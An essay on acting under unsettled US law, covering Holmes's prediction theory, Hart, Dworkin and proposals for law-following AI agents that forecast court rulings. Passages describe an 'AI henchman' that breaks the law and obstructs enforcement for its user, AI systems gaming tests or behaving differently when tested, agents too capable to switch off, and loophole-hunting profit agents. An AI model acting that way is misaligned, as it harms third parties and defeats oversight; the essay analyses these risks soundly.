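# Acting on unsettled law by predicting how courts would rule

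## Settled and unsettled law

A question of law is settled when a statute or a binding court decision clearly answers it, and unsettled otherwise. People often act on unsettled questions. A company sells a product that no legislature had in mind, or an employer relies on one reading of a vague clause, and a judge may tell them years later whether they broke the law. Lawyers who advise them mostly try to estimate what a court would decide. One school of thought, associated with the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, holds that a statement of law is nothing more than such an estimate. Some now propose that an AI agent meant to obey the law should likewise treat as law whatever the courts would predictably decide. Most of the detail below concerns the United States, because most of the writing on the proposal does.

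### How a question gets settled

The wording of a statute passed by Congress or a state legislature often makes clear how it applies. When it does not, and two sides dispute how the statute applies, a trial court finds the facts and applies the law to them. The losing side can appeal to an appeals court, and whoever loses there can ask the Supreme Court to take the case, which it seldom does. *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, 2025), a guide for law students at Georgetown University, lists 94 federal trial courts, called district courts, under 12 regional courts of appeals. A thirteenth, specialised appeals court hears patent cases. Lawyers call each region a circuit, and use the same word for its appeals court.

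A court must follow the decisions of higher courts that cover its territory, which are called binding precedent. Other decisions are only persuasive, so a judge may adopt their reasoning or ignore it. A district court in North Carolina, for example, has to follow the Fourth Circuit and the Supreme Court, but it can disagree with the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio. District court decisions don't bind any other court. Appeals courts usually decide cases in panels of three judges. Occasionally the full court hears an important case ("en banc"), and later panels must follow the result. An appeals court also follows its own earlier decisions unless it has a reason beyond disagreement to depart from them. Each state has its own court hierarchy, but the US Supreme Court has final authority on federal law, even in cases that began in state court.

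Wayne's example is a police search of a mobile home. Officers who have probable cause can search a car without a warrant, but they need a warrant for a house. Suppose that only the Third Circuit has ruled on mobile homes, and that it required a warrant. Police in Pennsylvania, which lies in that circuit, then have an answer, while police in Ohio have only an argument. (The Supreme Court did take up the question, in 1985.)

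Even in a binding decision, only the holding binds later courts. The holding is the ruling the court needed to decide the case. Other comments are *obiter dicta*, things "said in passing", which later courts need not follow. If judges allow the search of a motor home on a highway and add that a houseboat would be no different, the remark about houseboats is a dictum. The houseboat question stays open, though a sensible lawyer would treat the remark as a sign of how the court might rule. Drumm (2011), writing on a legal blog, warns that holdings and dicta can be hard to tell apart, and that judges sometimes blur the distinction deliberately.

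Settled law can also become unsettled again, because the Supreme Court can overrule itself. *The Supreme Court's Overruling of Constitutional Precedent*, a Congressional Research Service survey of such reversals, found them difficult to predict, partly because the Court has never given a full list of the factors it considers or explained how it weighs them.

### Three ways for law to be unsettled

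Some legal questions are unsettled because they are new. No court had reason to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment until people began suing over chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit alleging that a chatbot caused a teenager's suicide, the defendants asked a federal district court to hold that the output was protected speech, and the court declined. According to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, the court gave serious weight to the idea that protected speech must come from a human who chose to express something. Other courts don't have to follow a trial court's decision, so the question remains unsettled for other chatbot companies.

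Other questions come from ambiguous statutes. In the Clean Air Act, Congress required permits for building or modifying "stationary sources" of air pollution, but a source could be each boiler and smokestack or the whole plant. If each piece of equipment counts, a plant manager who installs a dirtier boiler needs a permit. If the plant counts as one source, the manager can cut emissions elsewhere on the site and may not need one. Justice Elena Kagan gave this example in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Her other examples included how much aircraft noise is consistent with "the natural quiet" of the Grand Canyon and when one population of squirrels is "distinct" from another. She argued that each phrase has more than one reasonable reading and that Congress did not choose among them.

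Sometimes courts have answered the same legal question differently. A worker who wants to sue an employer for discrimination usually needs a "right-to-sue" notice from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that investigates such complaints. An EEOC regulation allows the agency to issue the notice early if it probably cannot finish its work within 180 days. In one case summarised by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, the notice came after only 57 days. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the regulation is valid, which is called a circuit split. The law may therefore be settled for an employer whose only office is in a circuit that has ruled, but not for a national chain. The Supreme Court can end a split but need not, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *5 Circuit Splits To Watch At The High Court* see its declining interest in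 doing so as one reason its caseload has fallen to a historic low.

### Doubt about the law and other doubts

A person may be unsure whether an act is safe because of doubts about the facts or enforcement, rather than the law. The plant manager may not know how much the new boiler will emit, which is a factual question an engineer can help answer. Whether an inspector will ever visit, or whether the government would sue over one boiler, is a question about enforcement. Even if the manager had perfect measurements and knew an inspector would come, the meaning of "stationary source" would be just as unclear.

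For anyone who wants to treat predictions as law, a forecast of what a court would hold if it had the facts in front of it is a plausible guide to what is legal, because it concerns only the law. A forecast of what will happen to the person who acts is not, because it mixes all three doubts together, and plainly illegal conduct may have no consequences if it is hard to detect.

### Why more questions now wait for a court

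For forty years, people governed by an ambiguous federal statute could often look to how the agency in charge of it interpreted it. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's view that a whole plant could count as one stationary source. The Court also set out a two-step test. A court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even one the judges would not have reached.

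*Loper Bright*, a case about a federal fisheries rule, ended this. Six justices held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how courts review agencies, requires judges to use their own judgment on every question of law. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that statutes have a "single, best meaning", and that if a reading "is not the best, it is not permissible." Courts still review agencies' factual findings and policy choices deferentially, and Congress can expressly give an agency discretion. A judge may also find an agency's legal reading persuasive, but is no longer bound by it. In June 2025 the Court extended the point to civil enforcement cases under another statute, the Hobbs Act. District courts must work out the law's meaning for themselves in those cases too, while giving the agency's view "appropriate respect", according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic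 Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*.

The majority in *Loper Bright* thought that ending *Chevron* deference would sacrifice little certainty, because *Chevron* had let an agency change its reading of a statute whenever it liked. *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright* (Bressman and Stack, 2025) suggests that more was lost. It follows two decades of regulations that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had upheld under *Chevron*, and finds that agencies seldom reversed themselves afterwards. If that holds more widely, a regulation that had survived a challenge under *Chevron* was a fairly reliable guide to the law. A new regulation is now closer to an informed opinion until a court agrees with it.

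*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) covers 91 lower-court decisions from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. Judges agreed with the agency's reading in 52 of them (57%), compared with more than 70% in earlier studies of decisions under *Chevron*. Goodwin and Holm did the study for the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours regulation. With so few cases, chance alone could move the result by about ten points either way, and the mix of disputes may also have changed, so the direction of the change is more credible than its size.

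The breakdown is more useful to a forecaster than the average. The agency won 16 of the 18 cases in which judges concluded that Congress had given it discretion, and 4 of the 19 in which they found the wording unambiguous. Knowing in advance which description a judge will choose would therefore help a great deal, but Goodwin and Holm note that many terms could fit either.

The Court said that its *Chevron*-era holdings still stand, including the one on stationary sources. How far this protects earlier decisions is unsettled, as a critical reply to Goodwin and Holm concedes. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) lists questions that lower courts are still working out, such as whether the protection covers only the particular agency action a court upheld or also the interpretation behind it, and whether it extends to decisions of the appeals courts. These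 questions matter in the EEOC dispute because the circuits that upheld the early notices did so by deferring to the agency, and a later court treated that basis as no longer valid. Appeals courts also differ on how much weight an agency's view now deserves, as Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* (2025) reported a year after the ruling.

### What this means for an AI that follows the law

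In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed that developers should build some AI agents to obey the law for its own sake. They define an AI agent as a system that can do whatever a human expert can do at a computer. A law-following agent is designed to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. They care most about obedience to core parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and about agents that do the work of government officials. They do not insist on perfect obedience to every statute.

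They contrast it with what they call an AI henchman, an agent that is loyal to its user and breaks the law whenever doing so serves the user's interests. A henchman would still avoid many crimes, because getting caught would harm those interests. It considers doubts about enforcement, and it needs to know the law only to the extent that somebody will enforce it.

A law-following agent is supposed to refrain from actions that it believes would break the law, so it needs some belief about actions whose legality is unsettled. If it refused whenever a lawyer could argue that an action is illegal, it would turn down a great deal of lawful work, perhaps including most work with new technology. Treating everything as allowed until a court forbids it would let users get almost anything past the agent by finding an ambiguity. O'Keefe and his co-authors expect that an agent should sometimes consult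 human lawyers on difficult cases, but asking them about every legal question would lose much of the efficiency that makes agents worth using.

The agent could form its belief by reasoning from the legal materials to its own conclusion. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and that an agent ready to act on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. They find it more intuitively appealing for the agent to act on its prediction of how a court would likely decide, because this ties its conduct to people who already have the authority to resolve legal disputes. One limit they see is that some rules that bind the executive branch will probably never come before a court. The agent also must not count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon, because these could change the outcome of a case without making the conduct legal.

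Prediction would also partly relieve the developer of choosing a method of interpretation, such as reading statutes by their text or by their purpose. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on using law to guide AI systems, lists this among the choices that someone has to make. An agent that forecasts courts would not need a preferred method, but it would have to estimate which methods the relevant judges use.

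The idea came up again in August 2025, when more than forty scholars of law, computer science and related fields met at the University of Cambridge for the first workshop on law-following AI. The published proceedings call predicting judgments a crucial task for such agents, and tentatively suggest that "we may wish" them to judge the legality of an action by predicting "what some court(s) will do". The document does not claim to speak for every participant. It adds that prediction leaves out the giving of reasons, which is a large part of what legal systems do. It also does not specify which court's ruling to predict. This matters because a district court, a circuit and the Supreme Court might each answer differently.

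The proposal is so far only an outline. It leaves open whether a forecast of what courts would decide can substitute for law they have not yet settled, and what an agent should do when the forecast is too weak to act on.

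## Law as a prediction of what courts will do

The idea that law is a prediction comes from *The Path of the Law*, a lecture Oliver Wendell Holmes gave in 1897, when he was a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts. He later became a justice of the US Supreme Court. Holmes said that people pay lawyers because judges command the power of the state, and clients want to know when judges will use it against them. Lawyers study statutes and old cases to predict this. When they describe a client's contract dispute, they leave out that the client was wearing a white hat, because the hat would not affect what the court does.

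To keep law apart from morality, Holmes asked his listeners to look at it as a "bad man" would. The bad man wants to keep his money and stay out of jail, but doesn't care about right and wrong. He wants to know what the courts of Massachusetts or England are likely to do, not what follows from ethical principles or legal axioms. Holmes said he largely agreed, and that by "the law" he meant "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious".

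He then translated familiar legal ideas into these terms. The duty to keep a contract, in his view, is a prediction that you will have to pay damages if you break it, and nothing else. The bad man must pay the fair value of property he takes whether a statute permits the taking or he takes it wrongfully and cannot give it back. Holmes could think of only two minor rules under which it mattered whether the law called a taking wrong. He admitted that talk of duty makes more sense when a court orders a person to do something and jails him if he refuses, but he did not want to build a general theory on an exception.

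Holmes denied that any of this was cynical. He thought the practice of law tends to make good citizens, and he used the bad man as a device for learning what the law is. *The Descending Trail* (Alschuler, 1997) lists the prediction theory and the bad man's perspective as two separate ideas in Holmes. The two are separable, since a conscientious person may also want to know what a court would decide.

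Holmes also argued that judges do not reach their decisions by logic alone. He said that a judge can always read an unstated condition into a contract, and that whether she does so depends on her views about policy, which she may not be aware she holds. In the 1920s and 1930s, a group of American lawyers known as the legal realists built on this idea. They held that rules explain court decisions better when combined with facts about judges and circumstances.

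Jerome Frank, who later became a federal appeals judge, took this view furthest in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930). He wrote that there is "actual law" about a set of facts only after a court has ruled on those very facts. Until then there is only "probable law", which is a guess. Frank doubted that anyone could guess reliably, because it requires predicting which witnesses a judge or jury will believe. Karl Llewellyn, a professor at Columbia, told new law students in *The Bramble Bush* (1930) that what officials do about disputes is the law itself. Rules mattered to the extent that they helped students predict judges, and were otherwise "pretty playthings". He later conceded that his remark about officials was at best a partial truth. Llewellyn was more hopeful than Frank about forecasting, because he thought appeals judges responded in fairly steady ways to recurring types of situation.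 A law-following agent needs Llewellyn's kind of forecast more than Frank's, because it needs to know how courts would treat a type of conduct, which doesn't depend on how a particular witness performs at trial.

### Three claims about prediction

Someone who links law with prediction may be making a claim about what law is, namely that calling an act illegal just means that courts would rule against it. A more modest claim is that a forecast of a court's ruling is good evidence of what the law already is, because judges know the law better than most people do. A third, purely practical claim is that a person who must act on an unsettled question should go by the forecast, whatever the nature of law.

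Suppose a worker receives an early right-to-sue notice from the EEOC, in a circuit that has not ruled on whether such notices are valid. Her lawyer thinks the statute makes them invalid, but he expects the appeals court to uphold them. If law is nothing but prediction, he contradicts himself, because "valid" only means that the court would uphold the notice. If prediction is evidence of what the law is, his forecast should make him less sure of his reading of the statute, though he may still conclude that the judges will get it wrong. If prediction is a method for deciding what to do, he can advise her to sue now without changing his mind about the statute.

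The designer of an AI agent can therefore adopt prediction as a method and reject it as a definition of law. O'Keefe and colleagues leave room for exactly this. They acknowledge that the prediction theory has attracted substantial criticism, and reply that people may be justified in using it to decide how to act even if it is wrong about the nature of law. Most participants in the American legal system, they argue, already accept that courts say what the law is, and give weight to judicial readings even when no judgment binds them personally. (Some scholars, called departmentalists, deny that the other branches of government must defer to judges in this way.)

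The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compared law to medicine in "Persistent Questions", the opening chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), remarking that nobody has found it illuminating to define medicine as a prediction of what doctors will do. That seems right, but a patient can still sensibly act on what most doctors would recommend.

When the law is unsettled, it is less certain that a forecast of a court's ruling is evidence of the right legal answer than that the forecast is a good practical guide. It can be evidence only if a right answer exists before the court rules, and philosophers disagree about whether hard cases have one. The practical advice to act on the forecast can hold either way, because a court has authority to settle a dispute even if there was no right answer beforehand.

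### Hart's objections

Hart's book contains the best-known attack on the prediction theory. One objection starts from a judge on a country's highest court who is deciding a case. If every statement of law is a forecast of what courts will do, then her statement that a contract is void is a forecast of her own decision. But she needs a reason to decide one way or the other, and the forecast does not give her one, because she could predict either result and then make it come true. So when she states the rule, she must be doing something other than predicting. The legal philosopher John Finnis quotes Hart's conclusion that a judge's statement of a valid rule is part of the reason for the decision.

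In his chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart considered a possible defence of the prediction theory, that judges choose freely and cite rules afterwards for show. He accepted that some do. He thought most were more like experienced chess players, who may move a piece without thinking about the rules but would cite them if challenged.

The prediction theory could therefore at best describe what private people and their advisers say about the law. This is enough for an agent that advises a client or decides whether to carry out an order, but not for an agent that does a judge's work. Kolt (2026) notes in *Superintelligence and Law* that some US federal judges already use AI to research cases and draft opinions. If those systems worked by predicting courts, and courts adopted their answers, the systems would increasingly be predicting rulings that were themselves based on predictions.

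Another objection concerns people who are sure to escape punishment. In the chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart gives the example of a man who has a legal obligation to report for military service but has fled the country or bribed the court. If "he had an obligation" meant "he was likely to suffer for disobeying", it would be contradictory to say that he had an obligation but no chance of being punished. People say such things and understand each other, so "he had an obligation" must mean something else. Hart's more fundamental complaint was that the prediction theory leaves out how rules serve as reasons. When someone breaks a rule, others can predict a hostile reaction, but they also regard the breach as justifying it.

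Hart illustrated this with a traffic light. Someone who watches a busy street long enough can learn that cars usually stop when the light turns red, just as clouds usually mean rain. The drivers see the red light as a reason to stop, and they will criticise anyone who doesn't. Hart called the drivers' attitude the *internal point of view*. Someone who only records what people do takes an external one. People take the internal point of view when they use a rule as a standard for their own conduct and other people's, whether or not they believe the rule is morally good.

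Hart used the example of a game to answer a possible reply from sceptics about rules. The reply is that the law might as well be whatever the highest court says, because that court has the last word and telling it that it made a mistake changes nobody's legal rights. In Hart's game, the players at first keep score themselves by applying a scoring rule. Later they appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final. A player who then says "that was a run" is still applying the scoring rule, as the scorer is supposed to do. If the scorer disagrees, the scorer's ruling counts, but the player had not made a failed prediction.

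Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. The players in that game could do nothing except predict the scorer, who could never be wrong. In the ordinary game the scorer can make a mistake, and the mistake still counts. Occasional mistakes do not turn the ordinary game into scorer's discretion, but a scorer who constantly ignored the rule eventually would. Hart thought courts resemble the ordinary scorer, because the settled core of their rules gives them a standard they can fail to meet. He also pointed out that nobody would be a judge without rules that give some people's decisions authority.

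If Hart is right, a forecaster can predict a ruling correctly and still be wrong about the law, because the court itself can be wrong. But Hart accepted that where the rules don't settle a case, often all we can usefully offer is "a guarded prediction of what the courts will do". Much of the unsettled law on which an agent would need a forecast is of this kind. He added that such predictions usually work because judges treat rules as binding, just as we can predict that a chess player will move the bishop diagonally because we know the player accepts the rules of chess.

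### What the realists were claiming

Some later scholars think Hart was attacking a view that few realists held. The philosopher Brian Leiter argues on his blog, Leiter Reports (2012), that Hart misunderstood the realists. In *Realism, Hard Positivism, and Conceptual Analysis* (2009), he reads them as tacit legal positivists who identified law mainly by its source, such as a statute or an earlier decision. Hart was also a positivist, so on this reading the realists were closer to him than he realised.

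According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Legal Philosophy*, the realists thought that the accepted legal reasons could justify more than one result in most litigated cases, so a theory telling judges which result was correct would be of little use. They preferred to study which combinations of facts and reasons led to which decisions, as a psychologist or economist might. They could not have meant that law is only a prediction, because they needed some other idea of law to say that the law left the result open.

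This defence works better for the movement as a whole than for some of its slogans, such as Llewellyn's remark that what officials do is "the law itself", which sounds like a definition. Green (2011), in *Leiter on the Legal Realists*, argues that the realists did hold a prediction theory, but one that reduces law to regularities in how judges and other officials behave rather than to individual judgments. This version handles Hart's scorer example better, because a single ruling can depart from the general pattern and so be a mistake. It also gives a judge something to consult besides a forecast of her own decision, though it does not explain why she ought to follow the pattern.

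There is a similar dispute about Holmes. Luban (1997) argues in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer* that reading later realist or positivist ideas into Holmes's lecture distorts it, and that his taste for radical rhetoric led him to overstate his conclusions. His most famous sentence may therefore be a poor guide to his considered view. An AI designer doesn't need to resolve these disputes, because the realists' programme of studying what actually influences courts is useful to a forecaster whether or not they also offered a bad definition of law.

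### Which court, when, and after what argument?

"What would a court decide?" is too vague a question to forecast, and federal judges have to make it more precise. Federal courts can often hear disputes about state law when the parties are citizens of different states. Until 1938, federal judges in many of these cases could reach their own conclusions about the common law, the law developed through judges' decisions. In *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins*, the Supreme Court told them to apply the state's law as its legislature and courts had laid it down. If the state's decisions are inconclusive, a federal judge now makes an "Erie guess" about how the state's highest court would rule. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest this as a model for AI agents. The 1938 change also resembles the choice they discuss between an agent that follows its own legal conclusions and one that predicts a court's.

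An Erie guess predicts how the highest court of one state would rule. The nearest equivalent for federal law would be to predict how the Supreme Court would rule, but it hears so few cases that most disputes end in lower courts. A worker deciding whether to sue will probably care more about her own circuit. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that if agents instead followed the latest ruling by any court, a single district judge could change the behaviour of every law-following agent in the country. They suggest having a randomly chosen panel of district judges hear disputes about the law governing such agents.

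A lawsuit can take years, so a prediction has to specify when the court would rule. Holmes's bad man wants to know what the court will decide when his case gets there, so he also has to forecast retirements and appointments. An agent that wants to know what is legal now has more reason to imagine the case before today's court. The agent still can't assume that every old precedent will survive, because today's judges may already be ready to abandon one. Predicting today's ruling also won't fully protect the user, because a later ruling may apply to earlier conduct.

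The quality of the argument can also change the outcome. A large company may beat an opponent who has no lawyer or never turns up, even if its legal position is no better. If an agent counted such wins as evidence that the conduct was lawful, its users could do things to poor people that they could not do to rich ones. The agent would do better to forecast how a court would rule if competent lawyers had argued both sides. Few real cases closely match that description, so past decisions are imperfect data.

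The agent should also assume that somebody has brought the case, even under a statute that prosecutors have ignored for decades, because doubt about whether a law will be enforced is not doubt about what the law is. Judges making Erie guesses don't need this assumption, since the parties are already in front of them.

An agent must not count on bribery when it predicts a ruling, and neither may a federal judge predicting how a state's highest court would rule (an "Erie guess"). O'Keefe and colleagues cite the law professor Stephen Sachs for the example of a state supreme court whose deciding vote belongs to a justice who is easily bribed. Hart's draft evader, who bribed the court, raises the same problem. To exclude bribery, a forecaster needs some idea of which reasons are legally proper, and cannot get it just by predicting what judges do. I think prediction therefore can't be a complete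 definition of law, though it remains a usable method.

Some facts about a judge could improve a forecast of the ruling but aren't fair to consider. A bribe is a clear example, and a dislike of technology companies is probably another. A preference for dictionary definitions could also improve the forecast, and it is fair to consider.

Most states let federal judges *certify* an uncertain question of state law, which means sending it to the state's highest court instead of predicting the answer themselves. In *Mckesson v. Doe* (2020), a police officer injured at a protest in Louisiana had sued one of its organisers for negligence. The Fifth Circuit predicted that state law allowed the claim. The Supreme Court set that decision aside and said the judges should have asked Louisiana's highest court first, because the state law was uncertain and the answer affected freedom of speech. The Louisiana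 court confirmed in 2022 that its law did allow such a claim, as the Fifth Circuit had predicted. An AI agent can't certify a question. It can ask a human lawyer, but the lawyer will also be guessing if the law is unsettled.

### Agents stricter than the bad man

A law-following agent and a bad man could make the same forecast and act on it differently. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a court would find a business practice illegal, but only a 2% chance that anyone will sue. The practice would earn $100,000, and losing in court would cost $1 million. The expected penalty is $18,000 (0.9 × 0.02 × $1 million), so the bad man goes ahead. A law-following agent would refuse, because the chance of being sued has no bearing on whether the practice is legal.

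O'Keefe and colleagues compare the bad man to their AI henchman and say the henchman may be worse. Luban distinguishes the bad man, who breaks a contract and pays damages, from a "very bad man" who refuses to pay and obstructs anyone who tries to collect. A henchman would also refuse and obstruct if doing so served its user.

O'Keefe and colleagues are most concerned about government. Fear of prosecution or a lawsuit restrains officials who have little respect for the law. An AI henchman has no such fear, and legal immunities may protect the officials it works for. A would-be dictator also currently needs the help of soldiers and civil servants, some of whom might refuse. Replacing them with henchmen would remove that obstacle. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that societies have to tolerate some bad people, but developers decide how AI agents behave and need not build bad ones.

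Their alternative is an agent that behaves as if it took Hart's internal point of view, acting like someone who regards the law as imposing obligations. They leave open whether an AI can really have such an attitude. Kolt also finds the internal point of view attractive, partly because threats may not work well on AI agents. Authorities could in principle disable an agent, confiscate its assets or ban it from certain activities. But developers may not want to build in penalties that lose them business, humans may be unable to switch off a very capable agent, and nobody knows whether such threats would deter an agent.

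Kolt is less confident that developers can make an agent regard itself as bound by the law. Making agents follow instructions reliably is already hard, and distinguishing an agent with this attitude from one that merely complies is harder. AI systems also find shortcuts that satisfy a test without achieving its purpose, and they often behave differently when they recognise a test. The as-if standard avoids the question of what an agent really believes, but it doesn't solve this problem, because an agent that obeys the law only during tests would look law-following to its developer.

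Kolt hopes that an agent with the internal point of view would respect the spirit of the law as well as its wording. He uses an example from the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI all the world's financial data and laws and telling it to make as much profit as it legally could. Schneier expected it to find new loopholes, including some that people would never notice. An agent that relied only on predicting court rulings would avoid some of these, because judges sometimes look to a law's purpose and reject a scheme that fits only its wording. But it would still go ahead with a scheme that it expected judges to uphold.

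## Whether hard cases have a right answer

A forecast of a court's ruling can be evidence of what the law is only if the law already has an answer. Most American legal scholars think that in a fair number of cases it has none, and that the judge then decides on other grounds. Capps (2025), in *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, describes how strongly they feel about this. When Sonia Sotomayor told senators at her confirmation hearing in 2009 that the law "compels conclusions" even in hard cases, the law professor Louis Michael Seidman declared himself "disgusted". He wrote that unless she was committing perjury, she was intellectually unqualified for the Supreme Court. Yet the Court's majority took her side of the argument in *Loper Bright*, when it held that every statute has a single best meaning. (Sotomayor, by then a justice, joined the dissent.)

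### The murdering heir

The best-known defender of the view that hard cases have right answers is the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. One of his main examples is *Riggs v. Palmer*, which New York's highest court decided in 1889. Francis Palmer had made a will leaving most of his property to his grandson Elmer. Elmer, who was sixteen, feared that Francis would change the will and poisoned him. Francis's daughters sued to stop Elmer from inheriting. The state's statute on wills set out how to make and revoke a will but had no exception for heirs who murder. The lower courts ruled for Elmer.

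The highest court ruled against Elmer by five votes to two. Judge Robert Earl wrote that the legislature could not have intended such a result, and that statutes are subject to old maxims of the common law, including that nobody may profit from his own wrong. Judge John Gray dissented because the legislature had laid down how a person revokes a will, and Francis had not revoked his. The criminal courts had already punished Elmer, and Gray thought taking away the inheritance would add a penalty that no statute provided for.

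Dworkin noticed that each judge thought the law required his result, and that neither claimed to be filling a gap in the law with his own preferences. He also noticed that Earl's maxim works differently from a rule such as "a will needs two witnesses", which a will either satisfies or doesn't. The law sometimes lets people profit from their wrongs, as when someone who trespasses on land openly for long enough can become its owner. Dworkin called standards like Earl's maxim principles, and said that a judge has to weigh them against each other.

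### Hercules

Dworkin argues, roughly, that nearly every hard case has one right answer, even if nobody can prove what it is. In his view, law contains principles as well as rules, so a judge still has law to apply where the rules give no answer. She can rank competing readings of the law by asking which best fits and justifies past decisions. He thinks two readings will almost never tie in a legal system with as much past law as the American or English one.

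To show how a judge could find the right answer, Dworkin imagined Hercules, a judge with unlimited time and ability. In *Law's Empire* (1986), Hercules decides a real English case in which a mother suffered severe shock at the hospital after a careless driver had injured her family. Earlier courts had compensated people for shock suffered at the scene of an accident, but she had not been there. Hercules lists six possible principles. He rejects the one that allows compensation only for physical injuries, because past decisions contradict it. He also rejects the one that allows compensation for shock suffered at the scene but never later. It fits the earlier cases well, but he finds no reason of justice for drawing the line there.

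In the remaining steps, as Caputo (2025) describes them in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Hercules checks the surviving principles against the wider law of the community. If several still fit, he picks the one that shows the community's legal record in the best moral light. He considers both his own beliefs about what justice requires and the community's, and gives majority opinion less weight when constitutional rights are at stake.

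In *Riggs*, both readings fit existing law to some extent. Gray's fits the wording of the statute and the practice of enforcing wills strictly. Earl's fits other decisions that stopped wrongdoers from profiting, including an insurance case involving a murder. The choice then depends on which reading is morally better. In Dworkin's view, one of the two judges made a mistake about the law.

*Riggs* is decent evidence that judges treat some principles as binding, but weaker evidence that principles bind because of their moral merit. H. L. A. Hart could answer that Earl's maxim was already law because earlier courts had relied on it, or that Earl made new law and described it as existing law.

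The argument depends more on the claim that judges can rank the readings, and that claim is more doubtful. It requires that moral questions have right answers and that the certainty Gray cared about can be compared with the justice Earl cared about. Someone who thinks such values often have no common measure will expect many cases to have no best answer, however much past law there is. Dworkin replied that "neither side has the better case" is itself a moral judgment and needs an argument like any other. That seems right, but the sceptic may be able to give one. If judges can rank the readings, Dworkin's claim that ties are rare is quite plausible, because so many considerations bear on a case that an exact balance would be a coincidence.

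Even if Dworkin is right that hard cases have right answers, ordinary judges lack the abilities of Hercules, his imaginary ideal judge. Dworkin conceded that each of them relies on "a fairly individualized working conception of law", and that their judgments can become a matter of "feel or instinct". Two honest judges can therefore reach different results, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

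Hart's point that a correct forecast can still be wrong about the law would then apply to hard cases too. A lawyer who told Elmer in 1882 that the trial court would let him inherit would have predicted correctly but, on Dworkin's view and if Earl was right, would have misstated the law. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a court will uphold some practice, and that judges get questions of this kind right 80% of the time, whichever way they rule. The chance that the practice is lawful is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. The 80% is invented, and the real rate would be very hard to measure because nobody has a list of right answers to compare with the rulings.

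### Open texture and gaps

Hart thought that some cases have no answer until a judge supplies one. Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park. A family car is clearly a vehicle, but people may reasonably disagree about an ambulance. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of general words *open texture*. Lawmakers can't remove it in advance, because they can't foresee every situation and haven't decided what they want in those they didn't foresee. Rules of interpretation can reduce the doubt but not remove it, because they also use general words that need interpreting. Examples leave doubt too. A boy who watches his father take off his hat in church can't tell from that alone which details to copy. When a rule doesn't settle a case, Hart wrote, the judge must make "a fresh choice between open alternatives".

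Hardly anyone denies that general words have doubtful applications or that legislators lack foresight. Hart's argument is weaker where it infers that the law leaves a question open because its words are doubtful. Dworkin would say that the park rule's purpose and the surrounding principles can settle whether the rule bars an ambulance. *Riggs* also creates a difficulty for Hart. The wording of the wills statute wasn't vague as applied to Elmer, but the case was still hard, so open texture can't be the only thing that makes cases hard.

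In *The Authority of Law* (1979), Hart's former student Joseph Raz gave a more exact account of gaps in the law. He argued that people can identify the law from social sources, such as statutes and court decisions, without moral argument. A legal question can lack a true answer when these sources are vague, or when they conflict and nothing determines which one prevails. But he thought that mere silence leaves no gap, because an act that no source forbids is legally permitted. An agent dealing with new technology therefore has reason to doubt that a product is legal when an existing rule might apply to it, but not merely because no rule addresses it.

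Dworkin rejects Raz's starting point because he thinks that finding the law takes moral argument. Capps starts much closer to Raz, accepting that law is ultimately a complex social practice, but still doubts that the law has gaps. He tentatively argues that vagueness, ambiguity, silence and contradiction do not leave judges without an answer in American law. On vagueness he adopts epistemicism, the view that a vague word has an exact boundary that we cannot locate. On this view, there is a precise number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, though nobody could discover it. When two provisions conflict, he says, American law has "priority rules" that limit or void one of them. He excludes the choice of remedy from his claim because several combinations of prison, fines and probation might be equally good.

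Epistemicism is hard to reconcile with another part of Capps's account. He says that the law directs a judge to an outcome only if a competent judge could follow the rules that lead there. A rule telling someone to guess which number between one and twenty a machine has picked at random fails this test, because there is a right number but the rule doesn't guide anyone to it. A vague word with an undiscoverable boundary looks rather similar. Capps thinks judges can at least estimate. A judge choosing a prison term, for instance, can aim for the best length even though she can't expect to hit it exactly. This works well where a close estimate is almost as good as the exact answer, but it is less convincing when the answer has to be yes or no and the case lies close to the boundary.

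If Hart and Raz are right, a forecast of the ruling may be all there is to know about a case that falls in a gap in the law. An agent that told its user "this is illegal" would be overstating the law, while "a court would probably hold this illegal" would be accurate and complete. If the agent then refused to act, it would be deferring to a decision that judges have not yet made. It could mispredict that decision, but it could not be mistaken about the law, because no law would yet settle the question.

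### Whether judges can justify any result

Critical legal studies, a movement in American law schools in the 1970s and 1980s, made the more radical claim that existing statutes, regulations and decisions let a judge justify any result she wants in any case, as *On the Indeterminacy Crisis* (Solum, 1987) summarises it.

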